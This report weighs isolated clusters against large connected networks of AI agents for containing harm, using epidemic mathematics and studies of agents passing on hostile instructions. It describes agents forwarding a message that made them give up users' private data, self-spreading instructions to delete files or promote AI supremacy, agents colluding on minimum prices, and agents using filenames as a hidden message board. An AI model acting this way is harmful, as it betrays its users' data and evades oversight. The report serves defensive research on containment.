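# Small isolated clusters or large connected networks of AI agents: which contains harmful behaviour better

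## Two ways to arrange AI agents, and the argument for keeping them apart

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, using tools, memory and messages. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to read instructions and write replies, runs in a loop inside other software. It plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. The tools may be a web browser, a code editor or a company's files. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know.

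That effect needs a link, which is any path by which one agent's output can reach another. Links include messages, shared files, tools and memory. For example, an agent that enters a wrong figure in a shared spreadsheet influences every agent that later reads it, even if the agents never exchange messages. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few had connected their agents on purpose. Most had several agents that might interact only through shared documents, calendars or code.

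Suppose a company wants to run 1,000 agents. It can connect them in a single network, where any agent may influence many others, or divide them into 100 clusters of 10. Agents in the same cluster can influence one another, but the company intends to isolate each cluster from the rest. In the single network, 499,500 pairs of agents could be linked. Within the clusters, only 4,500 pairs could be, which is less than 1 percent as many.

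Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has run something close to the first arrangement. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that spent 28.7 hours writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Although each agent had its own virtual machine with no internet access, all 1,000 used one database to claim tasks and share notes, and they sent finished work to one code repository. A misleading note in that database could have reached any of the other 999 agents, so by the definition above this was one large network.

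### Connection and composition

The connection between agents in such a system (who can reach whom) is separate from their composition (how alike they are), though the two are easily confused. A thousand agents may all be copies of one model, or they may run on a dozen models from different developers, and either population can work as one network or in clusters.

Anthropic's theorem-proving team was a single network of copies. Clusters of copies arise if a software supplier sells the same ten-agent accounting team to 100 firms that have no dealings with one another. A single mixed network forms when organisations let their agents negotiate with those of customers and suppliers, each organisation having picked its own model; Reid and colleagues expect a good deal more contact of this kind between organisations. And if the 100 firms each bought from a different supplier and kept their agents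 to themselves, the result would be mixed clusters. (Mixing can also happen inside a cluster. Ten different models in every group is a different design from one model per group, though both count as mixed.)

The connections between agents and the composition of the group each matter on their own. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) found that agents with identical rules, cooperating more than 89 percent of the time, produced qualitatively different group behaviour depending only on the pattern of connections. Composition can affect behaviour even when agents are not connected. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a writing workshop in which agents received no guidance on subject matter. Several agents, in several different runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's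 Last Commission", which did not require agents in one run to have read work from another. Duplicate titles are harmless, but Anthropic infers that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others in the same position will probably make it too.

### Where the question comes from

The question comes from a proposal to connect AI systems on purpose. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a worldwide network of AI units that keep learning after release and share what they learn as data, parts of their trained models or whole models. The appeal is that the units would learn faster together, since one that finds a defence against a new cyberattack could pass it to all the others, and only one unit would have to make each serious mistake.

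Soltoggio and colleagues saw that bad knowledge would spread just as fast as good knowledge. What one agent learns from another may be wrong, or an attacker may have planted it. Worse, an agent might acquire an illicit capability and spread it before any human could step in. Deleting the knowledge from some agents, or shutting those agents down, might then not remove it from the collective.

They suggested several remedies. A close collective of trusted agents would restrict connections. Testing knowledge before using it, which they thought more effective, would keep the connections but filter what passes along them. A third remedy, a population of independent agents with possibly different goals, mostly concerns which agents make up the population. In Loughborough University's announcement of the paper, Soltoggio called such a population "a democracy of AI agents". The paper sets out a vision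 and does not test whether any of these remedies would stop harm from spreading.

A year later, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the ways groups of agents can fail into miscoordination (they share a goal but do not cooperate), conflict (their goals differ and they do not cooperate) and collusion (they cooperate where nobody wants them to). It also listed seven risk factors behind these failures. One of them, network effects, covers errors that spread from agent to agent and weaknesses that agents share because they run on similar models.

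This is reasonable for a catalogue, but it blurs the main distinction when choosing between one network and many clusters. Cutting links can stop an error from spreading, but it does nothing about a weakness that every agent already has. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists the two as separate failure modes. Its general warning that "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" applies to both.

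### What spreads

Here, "harmful element" means anything harmful that spreads among agents or that they have in common. The simplest kind is an instruction. Hammond and colleagues describe attacks in which each compromised agent automatically forwards hostile text to others.

A false belief can spread without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite asked it ten factual questions about the original story. Correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. Models have improved a great deal since, so this rate is not a reliable guide to current ones. The mechanism is harder to dismiss, because once a fact has dropped out of a chain of copies, no later copy can restore it without going back to the source.

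Goals can degrade in a similar way when one agent delegates a task to a second, which delegates part of it to a third. Agents can also follow conventions, which are behaviours they keep up because the others do. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight competing sellers, agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Unlike these problems, a built-in defect does not spread between agents. Every copy of the model has it from the start, and it appears when some input triggers it.

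### Three meanings of containment

One arrangement could contain harm better than another by lowering the chance of anything going wrong at all, the expected number of affected agents (the average over many imagined repetitions), or the chance of losing nearly all the agents at once. Which arrangement is better can depend on which of these we measure, as the example of the 1,000 agents shows.

Suppose an attacker hides a hostile instruction in material from outside. All outside material must pass through a gateway, a checkpoint that filters it. The single network needs one gateway, while the 100 clusters need one each. Each gateway has a 1 percent chance of letting the instruction through, independently of the others, and once inside, the instruction reaches every agent it can.

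| | One network of 1,000 | 100 clusters of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that anything goes wrong | 1% | 63% |
| Expected number of affected agents | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least 900 affected agents | 1% | practically zero |

The 63 percent is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, the chance that at least one of 100 gateways fails. The expected losses are equal because the network has a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 agents, while each of the 100 clusters has a 1 percent chance of losing 10. For the clusters to lose 900 agents, 90 gateways would have to fail independently.

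So the network does better than the clusters on the first measure, equally well on the second and worse on the third. If the company puts its whole security budget into the single gateway and halves the failure rate to 0.5 percent, the network's expected loss drops to 5 agents, compared with 10 for the clusters. The network is then better on two of the three measures, but it is still the only arrangement with a realistic chance of losing every agent.

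How the instruction gets in matters as much as how the agents are arranged. If there are no gateways and each agent has a 0.1 percent chance of picking up the instruction by itself, say from a web page, the chance that at least one agent does so is now 63 percent in both arrangements. But in the network, a single affected agent leads to the loss of all 1,000, so the expected loss is about 632 agents, while the clusters lose about 10 on average. Under these assumptions isolation looks far better, even though the agents themselves have not changed.

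The right measure depends on the harm. If a single agent leaking a single password would be a disaster, the first measure is the one to use, and the clusters with their 100 gateways do very badly on it. For harm that adds up, like wrongly paid invoices, the expected number is the right guide. The third measure is for losses that nobody could reverse, or that a company could repair only if it still had healthy agents to spare. Reid and colleagues (2026) similarly say that risk depends on both likelihood and severity, and that an organisation may accept a higher failure rate where the potential harm is minor. The case for isolation is strongest on the third measure, and people who argue about isolation without saying which measure they are using may not actually disagree.

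### The argument for isolation

The argument for keeping agents apart is usually only a sentence or two long. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), for instance, says that isolating sub-teams prevents local failures from destabilising a whole system. This is plausible, but it depends on at least four premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Harm passes along links, and more links mean more harm. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, supports the first half: network structure, routing rules and shared memory determine how fast a compromise travels and how hard it is to contain. The arithmetic above simply assumed as much. The second half is in dispute. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) compared ways of wiring language-model agents together, and the worst was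 a "barbell" of weakly coupled communities. Its explanation is that a divided structure incubates whatever behaviour already prevails, which in the games concerned was the harmful one, while a well-mixed network averages it out. Those communities still had some contact with each other, so the result does not condemn complete isolation. It does count against any general rule that fewer links mean less harm.

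2. Cluster boundaries really cut the links. The 4,500 pairs in the running example are the ones the company intended to leave, and agents may find or make others. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recounts that OpenAI agents in a supposedly independent setting used filenames as a hidden message board during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

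3. The cut links would have carried more harm than help. A link that can carry a hostile instruction can also carry a warning about it, or a correction, or a repair. Take the unit that Soltoggio and colleagues imagined, the one that finds a defence against a new attack. If it sits in one of 100 sealed clusters, the other 99 have to meet the attack without it.

4. Separate clusters do not fail together for a shared reason. The "practically zero" in the table holds only because the gateways fail independently. If all 100 run on the same model, an input that fools one may well fool the rest. The agents behind them may share defects too, since, as Reid and colleagues (2026) point out, one flaw can repeat identically across every agent that comes from a single specification. A trigger that reaches all the clusters could then take out 1,000 agents that have no link between them.

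## Harm that passes on a single contact, and how small clusters stop it

The first premise of the case for isolation, that harm passes along links and that more links mean more harm, is strongest for simple contagion. This is spread in which one contact can be enough to change an agent. A hostile instruction usually spreads this way, because an agent that is going to obey it needs to read it only once. The contact does not have to succeed every time. A message that fails nine times in ten still counts, as long as each contact brings its own chance of success, whatever the agent's other contacts are doing. (In complex contagion an agent changes only after several of its contacts have changed, and extra links can then slow the harm down.)

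Epidemiologists have modelled simple contagion for about a century. Their work shows how far harm spreads through one connected group, and how small clusters have to be to contain it if some harm can pass between them.

### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of agents that one affected agent goes on to affect while nearly all the others are still unaffected. An outbreak can grow only if R is above 1. In the simplest case, R is the number of contacts multiplied by the chance that each contact passes on the harm. If each affected agent writes to eight others, and each of those has a one-in-four chance of obeying, R is 2, so one affected agent leads to two more, and those two lead to four. If R is 0.5, 100 affected agents affect 50 more, those affect 25, and the spread soon ends.

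Growth slows once affected agents mostly contact agents that have already changed. Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, works out where it stops. Suppose a share z of N agents ends up affected. An agent that escaped must have escaped all zN of them. Each one reaches it with probability of about R/N, so the chance of escaping them all is (1 − R/N)^(zN), which for a large group is very close to e^(−Rz). The share that escapes is also 1 − z, which gives the final-size equation:

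z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

The equation can't be solved for z with ordinary algebra, but a guess is easy to check. If R = 2 and we guess z = 0.8, then e^(−1.6) is about 0.2, and 1 − 0.2 is 0.8, which matches the guess.

| R | Share of agents affected in a large outbreak | Chance that one affected agent starts a large outbreak, if all spread the harm for equally long | The same chance, if some spread it far longer than others |
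|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 31% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 94% | 67% |

The last two columns are there because z = 0 also solves the equation. Even when R is well above 1, the first affected agent may happen to affect nobody. If every affected agent spreads the harm for the same length of time and its contacts are independent, the chance of a large outbreak equals z, as Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba showed in *Epidemics with Two Levels of Mixing* (1997). If the times vary as Britton's main example assumes, with many short and a few long, the chance is only 1 − 1/R.

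Britton simulated 10,000 outbreaks in a community of 1,000, each starting from one case, with R = 1.5. About 68 percent died out early, close to the 67 percent that the theory predicts. Nearly all the others affected between about 480 and 680 individuals, leaving a clear gap in size between the small and large outbreaks. A record of harmful behaviour dying out is therefore weak evidence that a network of agents is safe. At R = 1.5, three introductions in a row die out about 30 percent of the time, and the fourth may still spread to more than half the agents.

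### Sealed clusters

The earlier example of 1,000 agents assumed that a hostile instruction reaches every agent it can. If it instead enters once and spreads with R = 2, it has an 80 percent chance of affecting about 800 agents in a single network, so the expected loss is about 640. In a sealed cluster of ten, it can affect at most ten. If each affected agent has a 2 in 9 chance of affecting each of the other nine, so that it would still affect two on average, an exact calculation gives a mean outbreak of 7.5 agents, which is about 85 times smaller than the expected loss in the single network.

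Isolation helps much less at R = 0.5. The mean outbreak in a large network is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 agents, and in a sealed cluster of ten it is slightly smaller, so the boundaries spare less than one agent per incident. For simple contagion, then, the benefit of isolation depends almost entirely on R being above 1, and a company that can push R below 1 by other means gets most of that benefit without cutting any links.

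### Clusters that leak

Few boundaries are perfect. Let e be the leakage, the expected number of agents outside its own cluster that one affected agent affects. If an outbreak affects a share z of a cluster of m agents, there are m × z affected agents, and each affects e agents elsewhere. One affected cluster therefore seeds

m × z × e

others. This is a reproduction number for whole clusters, and it has the same threshold of 1. Take z = 0.8 and e = 0.05, meaning that on average only one affected agent in twenty passes the harm outside. Clusters of 10 then seed 10 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.4 others each, and the outbreak dies out. Clusters of 100 seed 4 others each, and it goes on. The limit is 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.05) = 25 agents.

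Ball and colleagues proved the general form of this rule for populations in which individuals mix often with their own household or group and rarely with everyone else. A large outbreak is possible only if the mean size of an outbreak inside one group, multiplied by the number of outside infections per case, is above 1. They describe the inside contacts as amplifying the outside ones. Even if each affected agent passes little harm outside its cluster, a big cluster can pass on much more in total because more agents in it can be affected.

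The amplification can make a boundary nearly useless. Suppose that in clusters of 100, each affected agent affects on average two others inside its cluster and 0.05 outside, so that 40 of every 41 transmissions stay within the cluster. In a large population, an outbreak that takes off would still reach about 95 percent of the clusters and 76 percent of all agents. Without boundaries, it would reach about 80 percent of agents.

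In the rule, z must be the average share of a cluster affected across all introductions, including those that die out early. The 0.8 from the final-size equation is the share affected in a large outbreak, and a leak into another cluster has only an 80 percent chance of starting one. For large clusters the correct product is therefore m × z² × e, with z = 0.8, which gives 3.2 for clusters of 100 and raises the limit from 25 agents to about 31. For clusters of ten, the exact mean of 7.5 affected agents gives a product of 0.37. Neither correction changes which clusters contain the harm.

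A bigger complication is that z itself depends on cluster size, in a way that depends on how the agents communicate. *The epidemiological footprint of contact structures* (2023) notes that if each pair has a fixed rate of contact, the average number of contacts per individual grows with the size of the group. This is a reasonable picture of a shared notebook that every agent reads. It is a poor picture of agents that each exchange messages with a few colleagues, however many there are. With e = 0.05 in both cases, the difference looks like this:

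| Spread inside the cluster | Clusters of 10: mean outbreak | Clusters of 10: others seeded | Clusters of 100: mean outbreak | Clusters of 100: others seeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent would affect 2 colleagues, whatever the cluster size | 7.5 agents | 0.37 | 64 agents | 3.2 |
| Each pair has the same 2% chance of passing it on | 1.2 agents | 0.06 | 64 agents | 3.2 |

In the shared-notebook case, small clusters do better because they have fewer agents that the harm can reach and because it usually doesn't start spreading inside them.

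The rule also assumes that there are many clusters of similar size and that leaks land in them at random, so that most leaks hit a cluster that is still clean. A hub such as a mail service that every cluster uses could violate these assumptions, because one affected agent might reach dozens of clusters through it. The rule further assumes that all agents are equally easy to affect, which is less likely if they run on different models.

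The most doubtful assumption is that leakage stays the same when clusters shrink. A team of 100 agents may have every skill and file it needs, while a team of ten may have to ask outside for half of them. Outbreaks die out among clusters of ten if leakage stays below about 0.13 (1 ÷ 7.5), compared with about 0.016 for clusters of 100. But if splitting the larger teams raised leakage from 0.05 to 0.15, each small cluster would seed an average of 1.1 others, and the outbreak could continue.

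### Where protection does the most good

The same mathematics applies when a company can make some agents immune. Ball and colleagues worked through an example with groups of 1,000, in which each case would infect about three others in its own group and one elsewhere. Without vaccination, one infected group infects about 900 others. Suppose there is enough vaccine for 80 percent of the population. If it goes to every member of 80 percent of the groups, each unprotected group that becomes infected still infects 180 others. If it goes to 80 percent of the members of every group, each case infects an average of 0.6 others in its own group instead of 3. The mean outbreak within a group then shrinks to 2.5 cases, and each infected group infects only 0.5 others on average, so the outbreak ends.

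That result is fragile, though. If just 1 percent of the groups have only half their members protected, a large outbreak is possible again. For a company with many agent clusters, this suggests protecting most agents in every cluster before protecting every agent in a few, and looking hard for any clusters it missed.

### How contagious real agents are

This would matter little in practice if harm passed between AI agents too rarely for R to exceed 1. Researchers have known since 2024 that harm can spread by itself. *Agent Smith* demonstrated this with malicious images among agents that can process images, and *Prompt Infection* with hostile text among cooperating agents. More recent studies estimate the chance of transmission.

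Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas or goals that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. To find ideas that spread, they had a language model write and revise candidates over many generations, keeping the most successful. One of their two experiments was a chain of brief meetings in which two agents could exchange messages, then forgot the conversation except for what they had written to files. A language model judged whether the newcomer's files contained both the idea and directions to spread it. Newly affected agents then met new ones, for up to ten steps.

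The first tests used four ideologies. Two were mostly harmless, a devotion to whales and a concern for the welfare of AI systems. The others called for the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. Some of the four travelled the whole chain, but their content tended to drift as agents reworded it. One message about American dominance became, after several steps, a message about the agents' dependence on their Linux software. It kept spreading just as well, so the number of agents passing on a message can be a poor measure of how many have adopted the original goal.

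Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested four instructions to act, ranging from leaving an advertisement in a file to deleting a user's files. Agents mostly copied these word for word, and the rate of transmission stayed roughly constant after a small drop at the second step. The rate depended heavily on where the agent stored the instruction. Each agent had a file of standing instructions that it read at the start of every session and could edit. Agents passed on an instruction in 55 percent of meetings when it was in that file, but in 17 percent when it was in an ordinary file, mostly because they never brought it up. Since 88 percent of affected agents had the instruction in their standing file, the average was about 50 percent.

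As Papadopoulos and colleagues point out, an idea tends to spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of transmission. If p is 50 percent, that threshold is two. In a cluster of ten where every affected agent meets all nine colleagues once, R would be about 4.5, and a large outbreak would affect almost the whole cluster. These laboratory conditions were chosen to favour spread, and the agents have little else to do, but they show that R can be far above 1.

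Sometimes the harm does not spread at all. Nearly all the main tests used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because these small, fast models were more susceptible than others. All four instructions to act spread on both models, but neither the theft of secrets nor the harmful ideologies spread on Haiku. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on anything, even when the researchers placed the instruction in its standing file. Capability does not reliably predict resistance, however, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku to the instructions to act.

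Agents with a task to do often forgot to pass the idea on, and agents that believed they were on a social network trusted strangers less. On a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same method failed to produce an idea that spread, and only a version that relied partly on ordinary malicious software had moderate success. On the real Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread such an idea but no sign that any had been very successful.

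The most effective defence was a short paragraph in the agent's standing instructions, warning that some patterns of thought try to spread themselves. It stopped transmission entirely in the chain, and it still worked when the researchers evolved new messages against it. Some warned agents persuaded the affected agent to clean its own files. Such a warning is a way to bring R below 1 without removing any links, which is the alternative to isolation that followed from the arithmetic. It is uncertain how well the warning would work against other kinds of harm. It describes almost exactly the attack in the experiment, and it seems less likely to help against a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, which does not look like an attempt to spread anything.

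Removing the harm once it has spread is harder than preventing it. The final-size equation assumes that an agent which stops spreading the harm cannot catch it again, but an agent restored from a clean copy is as susceptible as before. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once an idea is widespread, operators may have to reset most of the affected agents at once, or the agents they haven't reset will reinfect the others. Clusters should make this easier, because an operator would have to reset ten agents together rather than 1,000.

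### A live network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests in a less artificial setting, an internal platform with more than 100 agents. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, and each acted for a human user. They had weeks of history posting in forums, trading and exchanging messages. The researchers sent one agent a message, presented as a game, that told it to hand over private data and forward the message to another agent of its choice. The message passed through all six agents in the test group, and each gave up its user's data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

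Every transmission succeeded, but the reproduction number (R) was only 1 because each agent forwarded the message to one other. The harm spread to one new agent at a time and never multiplied. Capping the number of agents each one may write to also caps R, even when every transmission succeeds. Microsoft Research recommends limits of this kind on the rate of messages and the number of steps a message may travel, along with quarantine for suspected outbreaks.

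Another test started with a false accusation against one agent. It drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. This is less clearly simple contagion, because the agents could see how many others had joined in, and votes made the accusation more prominent. In a third test, an attacker obtained a user's medical schedule and other personal details without contacting that user's agent. The attacker asked an intermediary to request them, and the intermediary rewrote the request in a way that removed every trace of the attacker. An agent allowed to communicate across a cluster's boundary could leak information in the same way, and the agent receiving the request would see only a polite question from an agent it works with.

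Protection spread over the same network as the attacks, so sealed clusters would have blocked both. After the attacks set off a discussion, one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

### What the experiments say about cluster size

The relay message at Microsoft travelled through a group of six agents, and the other two main experiments on connected groups also used six. These experiments can show whether the shape of a small group matters, but not how clusters of 10 compare with clusters of 100.

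Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, arranged six agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, in five different shapes. One agent was an attacker that argued for wrong answers. The other five answered questions over ten rounds, each time reading what their neighbours had written. Before any discussion they got about 94 percent of the factual questions right, 64 percent of the common-sense questions and 87 percent of the maths problems. After ten rounds their accuracy was as follows:

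| Shape | Facts | Common sense | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84.2% | 65.4% | 83.7% |
| Cycle | 78.2% | 61.4% | 83.9% |
| Binary tree | 75.0% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Star | 66.8% | 53.5% | 84.8% |
| Complete (every pair linked) | 80.4% | 58.3% | 85.8% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected and larger systems are more vulnerable, but their results support this only in part. The complete network, which has the most links possible, held up second best of five on facts, third best on common sense and best on maths. If links alone caused the damage, it should have come last on all three.

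The attacker's position is a better explanation. The network measures that Yu and colleagues report imply that the attacker sat at one end of the chain, with one neighbour, and at the hub of the star, with five. They also imply that each outer agent in the star was linked to two other outer agents as well as the hub, so the attacker wrote one of every three messages that a normal agent read. In the complete network, the attacker also reached all five agents directly, but it wrote only one in five of the messages each of them read. The extra links gave these agents more correct answers to weigh against the wrong one, which would make no difference in pure simple contagion.

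In the first version of the study, from October 2024, Yu and colleagues reported that even the attacker's accuracy on the factual questions rose in the second round, by an average of 36 percentage points in three of the shapes. This makes the test rather mild, because the attacker itself was corrected.

There is less evidence on size. When Yu and colleagues added normal agents while keeping one attacker, one series of results rose from 78.2 to 82.6 percent and another fell from 75.0 to 71.1 percent. The text labels these series as the tree and the star, but their starting values match the cycle and the tree in the main results. Whichever labels are right, adding agents had no consistent effect. These results also come from enlarging one connected group, which is different from dividing a fixed number of agents into more or fewer groups.

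*NetSafe* is more convincing on which kinds of harm spread. Biased statements barely spread in any network shape. In a test of openly harmful content, five compromised agents surrounded one normal agent. The normal agent's replies scored 0.10 for toxicity, while the compromised agents' replies averaged 0.92. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that harmful ideas spread less readily than benign ones. The harm most likely to have an R above 1 is therefore harm that models do not detect, such as a plausible wrong answer or a destructive command that looks like routine maintenance.

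The second experiment in *Mind Viruses* comes closest to testing a boundary. Six agents shared a coding project, and one of them started with an ideology and could do nothing except send messages. It could write to all five colleagues in one version, and in the other to only one, which could write to the rest. When it could write to everyone, agents in teams running on Gemini 3 Flash adopted a belief in AI supremacy and dropped their work to pursue it, although seriously harmful actions were rare. When its messages had to go through the intermediary, far fewer agents adopted the ideology on either Gemini or Haiku, because most of the spread in the first version had come directly from the original agent, and the agents it converted were much less persuasive.

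This supports the view that a narrow connection between groups can stop harm that spreads easily within one. But Papadopoulos and colleagues had evolved those ideas in the version where the first agent could reach everyone, so the ideas had not been selected for their ability to survive being passed on. When they selected for that ability in the chain of meetings, the resulting instructions maintained their rate of transmission from one step to the next. A boundary that stops today's accidental errors may therefore be much less effective against an attacker who has practised getting instructions across boundaries.

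## Harm that spreads by majority, and why more connections can resist it

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, extra links helped agents resist the attacker. Such links typically help against complex contagion, in which an agent changes only after several of its contacts, or a large enough share of them, have changed. The premise that more links mean more harm is weakest for this kind of contagion.

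*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) contrasts simple and complex contagion in human societies. Its examples of complex contagion include risky social movements, avant-garde fashions and unproven technologies. Among AI agents, the most likely candidates for complex contagion are conventions, doubtful claims and anything the agents decide by vote.

### Why each contact counts for less

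Duncan Watts proposed the standard model in 2002. Each agent has a threshold φ and changes once at least that share of its contacts has changed. *Single-Seed Cascades on Clustered Networks* (2015) justifies using a share on the grounds that an agent can absorb only so much information, so each contact matters less the more contacts the agent has.

Suppose the harm starts with one agent. For a neighbour with k contacts, the affected share is then 1/k, and the neighbour changes only if 1/k is at least φ. With φ = 0.3, a neighbour with three contacts changes, and a neighbour with four does not.

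The 2014 review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* compares the conditions for the two kinds of spread. Here k is the average number of contacts. Simple contagion spreads widely when the transmission rate is above 1/k. In Watts' model, one affected agent can start a large cascade only if the threshold is below 1/k. Adding contacts lowers 1/k, which helps simple contagion spread but hinders cascades in Watts' model.

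Cascades also stop when agents have very few contacts. Whitney explains in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* that with fewer than about one contact per agent, the network breaks into disconnected pieces, while at the other extreme, agents hold out because most of their contacts are stable. Sealed clusters depend on the first effect and large dense networks on the second. Designs between these extremes are most at risk because they have enough links for harm to spread, but so few per agent that one or two bad contacts can sway an agent.

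Complex contagion also has trouble crossing boundaries. Centola and Macy found that its spread depends mainly on how wide the bridges between groups are. If one of two ten-agent clusters has gone bad, an agent in the other still has nine good colleagues, so with one link to the bad cluster, one in ten of its contacts is bad. At a threshold of 30 percent, it would need four such links (4 of 13) to turn bad. A false belief may therefore fail to spread across a link that would let a hostile instruction through.

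That protection is weaker if agents sometimes adopt a behaviour before enough of their contacts have. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) showed that long-distance links speed up the spread in that case. For example, if an agent has a 1 percent chance of yielding when one in ten of its contacts is bad, it has a 63 percent chance of yielding at least once in 100 independent encounters of this kind.

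### When 30 percent of the group is enough

Take the 1,000 agents again, either in one network or in 100 sealed clusters of ten. Suppose an ordinary agent gives way once 30 percent of its whole group is bad, and each agent has an independent 5 percent chance of being bad from the start. The single network has about 50 bad agents, far fewer than the 300 it would take, and it holds. A cluster tips if it happens to contain three or more. The chance of that is 1 minus the chances of none, one and two:

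1 − 0.95¹⁰ − (10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹) − (45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸) ≈ 0.0115

So about 1 percent of clusters tip, and the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 69 percent. The comparison changes as the share of bad agents rises:

| Bad at the start | One network of 1,000 | Clusters of 10 that tip | Ordinary agents lost in the clusters, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Holds | 1.2% | 8 of 950 |
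| 10% | Holds | 7% | 48 of 900 |
| 25% | Holds | 47% | 299 of 750 |
| 35% | Falls entirely | 74% | 431 of 650 |

Splitting agents into clusters replaces a rare total failure with frequent small ones. Which arrangement loses fewer agents on average depends on how often the share of bad agents is high. If that share is usually 5 percent but occasionally 35 percent, clusters lose fewer agents on average only if the periods at 35 percent make up more than about 3.5 percent of the time.

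An attacker who can choose where to put the bad agents does much better against the clusters than against the single network. Taking over all 1,000 agents requires 300 bad agents in either case. But three are enough to take over one cluster, so 50 can take over 16 clusters, while even 299 achieve nothing in the single network.

The clusters are weak largely because they are so small. In a cluster of 20, six agents would have to be bad to tip it, and if 5 percent of agents are bad, the chance that any of the 50 clusters tips is below 2 percent. Clusters of 20 are also under the limit of 25 to 31 agents that stopped simple contagion in the earlier leaky-cluster example. With these invented numbers, at least, a company could protect against both simple contagion and harm that spreads by majority.

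### How many contacts it takes to sway a language model

The example assumes that 30 percent is enough in a group of any size. Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested this assumption in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They told a small open model, Mistral 7B, to act as a social media user who wants to maximise engagement. They showed it a political post, told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would share it. They repeated the question 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of supporters among them.

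The share needed to make sharing more likely than not fell steeply as the number of contacts rose:

| Contacts | Share of contacts needed | Number of contacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6 or 7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9 to 14 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12 to 18 |

An agent with more contacts needs more of them to share a post before it shares the post too, but the number needed rises much more slowly than the number of contacts. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the agent did so between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post.

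This is a serious problem for the claim that large networks resist better. If 10 percent of all agents are bad, an agent with 20 contacts sees about two bad ones and will usually resist. An agent with 152 contacts sees about 15, which is around its tipping point. If the threshold in a fully connected network of 1,000 were below 5 percent, every row of the earlier table would show the single network falling. Baumann and Starnini measured only up to 155 contacts, so their results don't give a threshold for that network, where each agent has 999.

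Well-connected agents also get more chances to give way. In the simulations, an agent that declined to share was asked again whenever another contact shared. If f(i) is the chance that it shares when i contacts have done so, the chance that it has shared by the time m have is

F(m) = 1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(m))

An agent with a 10 percent chance at each of ten steps ends up sharing 65 percent of the time.

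Both effects appeared in networks of 1,000 agents. For three of the four posts, a random network with an average of five contacts per agent tipped from a smaller starting group than one with an average of two. Networks with hubs, which are agents with many more links than most, generally tipped more easily still. In these networks, between 6 and 15 percent of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the network. The agents had no memory, could not take back a share, and had instructions that may reward joining a crowd, so an agent deciding whether to delete a database might respond quite differently.

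In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked small open models to accept or decline a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston after telling them how many of ten peers had accepted it. They varied the forecast, its source and the agent's character. The main model accepted a plausible forecast when three experts supported it, but needed the support of more than nine peers if they were described as unreliable. Agents told to be credulous accepted even implausible forecasts from a single peer, while agents told to be very sceptical were never persuaded.

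The same false claim can therefore spread by simple contagion in one population and by complex contagion in another, and a few sentences of instructions can determine which occurs. To work out which arrangement is safer, a company has to know how its own agents respond to the harm as well as what the harm is.

Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 agents in networks with the same average number of links. Some networks were clustered, meaning that an agent's neighbours were mostly neighbours of each other, and others had nearly random links. For claims near the tipping point, belief reached an average of 67 percent of agents in the clustered networks and 43 percent in the nearly random ones. A second model and a second type of claim gave smaller differences in the same direction. Beliefs spread more easily in tight local groups because members hear them from several neighbours at once.

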